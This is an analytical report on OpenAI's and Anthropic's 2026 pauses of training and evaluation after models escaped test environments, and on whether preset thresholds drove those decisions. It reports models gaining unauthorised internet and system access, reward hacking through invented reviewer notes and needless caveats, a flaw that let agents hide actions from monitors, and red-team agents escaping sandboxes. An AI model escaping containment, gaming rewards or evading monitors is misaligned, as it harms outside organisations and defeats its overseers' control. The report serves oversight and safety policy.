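OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) linked the company's new security rules to the break-in. Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every use of models with tools.

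OpenAI separately slowed the release of Astra, a model not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability, a level already defined in its Preparedness Framework. It added monitoring whenever Astra used tools and held back work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing its own model over such concerns.

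A threshold fixed in advance influenced this decision, but it measured what Astra could do rather than how often safeguards failed in use. OpenAI acted before it concluded, on 1 September, that Astra met the threshold. Acting early was sensible because an unnecessary delay loses a few weeks of work, while a model with such abilities could do serious damage if its containment failed. The threshold may soon change, as OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

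OpenAI extended the hold on its largest planned training run so that smaller runs and evaluations could provide more evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

The same document reports that in a simulation based on the July incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Both are large improvements, but OpenAI hasn't published what result would have kept the run on hold. The large runs were also meant for future versions of Astra, whose behavior could change with further training.

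### OpenAI's September pause

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and the company then paused training of its most capable models.

OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later.

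During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. In the statement quoted by The Tribune, the company said it had found no easy way onto the internet that its monitors would have missed. Harder routes may remain, as may routes that the monitors would notice, so safety still depends heavily on the monitors.

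On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found a flaw in that monitoring during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used the flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

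OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August could explain why the company stopped the run in which the incident happened, but the rule did not require it to pause all training of its most capable models. OpenAI chose the wider pause on its own judgement. The search for weaknesses supports that decision, because the agents found faults well beyond the original configuration error.

### Anthropic's halt to evaluations and training

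OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing records of its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Anthropic stopped all such evaluations that same day, when it saw that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

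The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice the problem. The affected organisations had not detected the activity either. Anthropic acted within a day of noticing it.

The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, of which only 6 were involved in the incidents. Before July, Anthropic generally checked only a sample of the records of runs, after the runs finished. Anthropic doesn't give the sample size, but a random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the 6, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Testing each environment for internet access before each run would have been far more reliable, and Anthropic now asks its partners to do this.

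Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside evaluations of unreleased models' cyber abilities and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are the simulated tasks on which a model trains.

Outside evaluations resumed with isolated test systems, checks before each run, explicit limits in the prompt, and real-time monitoring. Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations after installing a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed manual review or a better classifier. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's, although they mostly cover which safeguards must be in place rather than how well they must work.

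*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic said little about the training pause, which seemed smaller than OpenAI's. It also argues that every attempted escape, successful or not, is a failure of alignment. Anthropic reported that its models had exploited some configuration errors in its own test environments without compromising outside systems, but it did not say how many escapes they had attempted. The rate of attempts would be a useful leading indicator because it could rise before any attempt succeeded.

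### Earlier problems in Anthropic's training

Anthropic had already interrupted training twice in 2026. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. Staff had noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding needless caveats to earn a reward for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic restored a version saved before the model had learned this behaviour and changed the training environments to prevent the model from learning it again.

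By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. One of Ratiu and colleagues' meta-indicators is meant to detect this kind of backlog. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairing them. Anthropic has not published a backlog limit that would have triggered the freeze.

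A later experiment supports using the share of faulty environments as a leading indicator. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. Koopman wants this kind of evidence for a leading metric. But all 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show what share would be acceptable.

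### Did a threshold trigger any of these decisions?

| Decision | What prompted it | Limit set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of models** | | |
| GPT-4o rollback | User feedback and early use | None known |
| Fable 5 suspension | Government order after an outside report | None known |
| Long-running model suspended | Unwanted actions during internal use | None known |
| **Training and evaluation** | | |
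| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face break-in | None known |
| Astra slowdown | Preliminary test results | Yes, for capability |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unauthorised internet access | Only for stopping the affected activity |
| Anthropic's halt in July and August | OpenAI's disclosure and its own review | None known |
| Anthropic's February rollback | Signs of reward hacking | None known |
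| Anthropic's April freeze | More faulty environments than it could fix | None known |

Only the Astra slowdown clearly followed from a threshold set in advance. The others were responses to incidents, unexpected behaviour, a growing backlog or an outside order.

The companies may have unpublished internal thresholds. A company has little reason to announce that an automated limit stopped a training run for an hour, so the public record may omit cases in which thresholds worked well. It probably also omits cases in which a company saw a warning and continued.

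News coverage can't fill this gap because it relies mainly on the companies' own statements about what they stopped and when. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic's training pause had probably begun by then, but Axios could not report it until September, after the company had disclosed it, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

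The companies also publish too little data to show whether their repairs worked. To compare the rate of unauthorised actions before and after a pause, outsiders would need to know how many runs there were in each period and whether the monitoring had changed.

### Why the companies rely on judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that tests miss important failures. OpenAI argues that test conditions never perfectly match real use. It also says that each step a long-running model takes can look acceptable while the steps together lead to something nobody would approve, so limiting individual actions would not prevent the problem. Anthropic says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in the July incidents, and that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find in advance.

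But people can also make the wrong decision despite a warning. OpenAI's managers let good test results outweigh their testers' doubts about GPT-4o. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and the company is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

A company could reduce both kinds of mistake by blocking a release when either the metrics or the testers indicate a problem, but it would then have more false alarms. If the metrics wrongly flagged 5% of sound updates and the testers 10%, and their mistakes were independent, the company would delay about 14.5% of sound updates. These delays may be reasonable when an update reaches hundreds of millions of people within two days.

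An automatic stop works best for a condition that a company can measure directly, such as a coolant leak in a reactor. If a test environment is supposed to have no internet access, a single connection disproves the claim. Anthropic now has a classifier that ends an evaluation if a model unexpectedly gets internet access, and OpenAI's training now stops automatically in the same situation. Neither company has announced a similar limit for problems that develop gradually, such as an increase in sycophantic answers.
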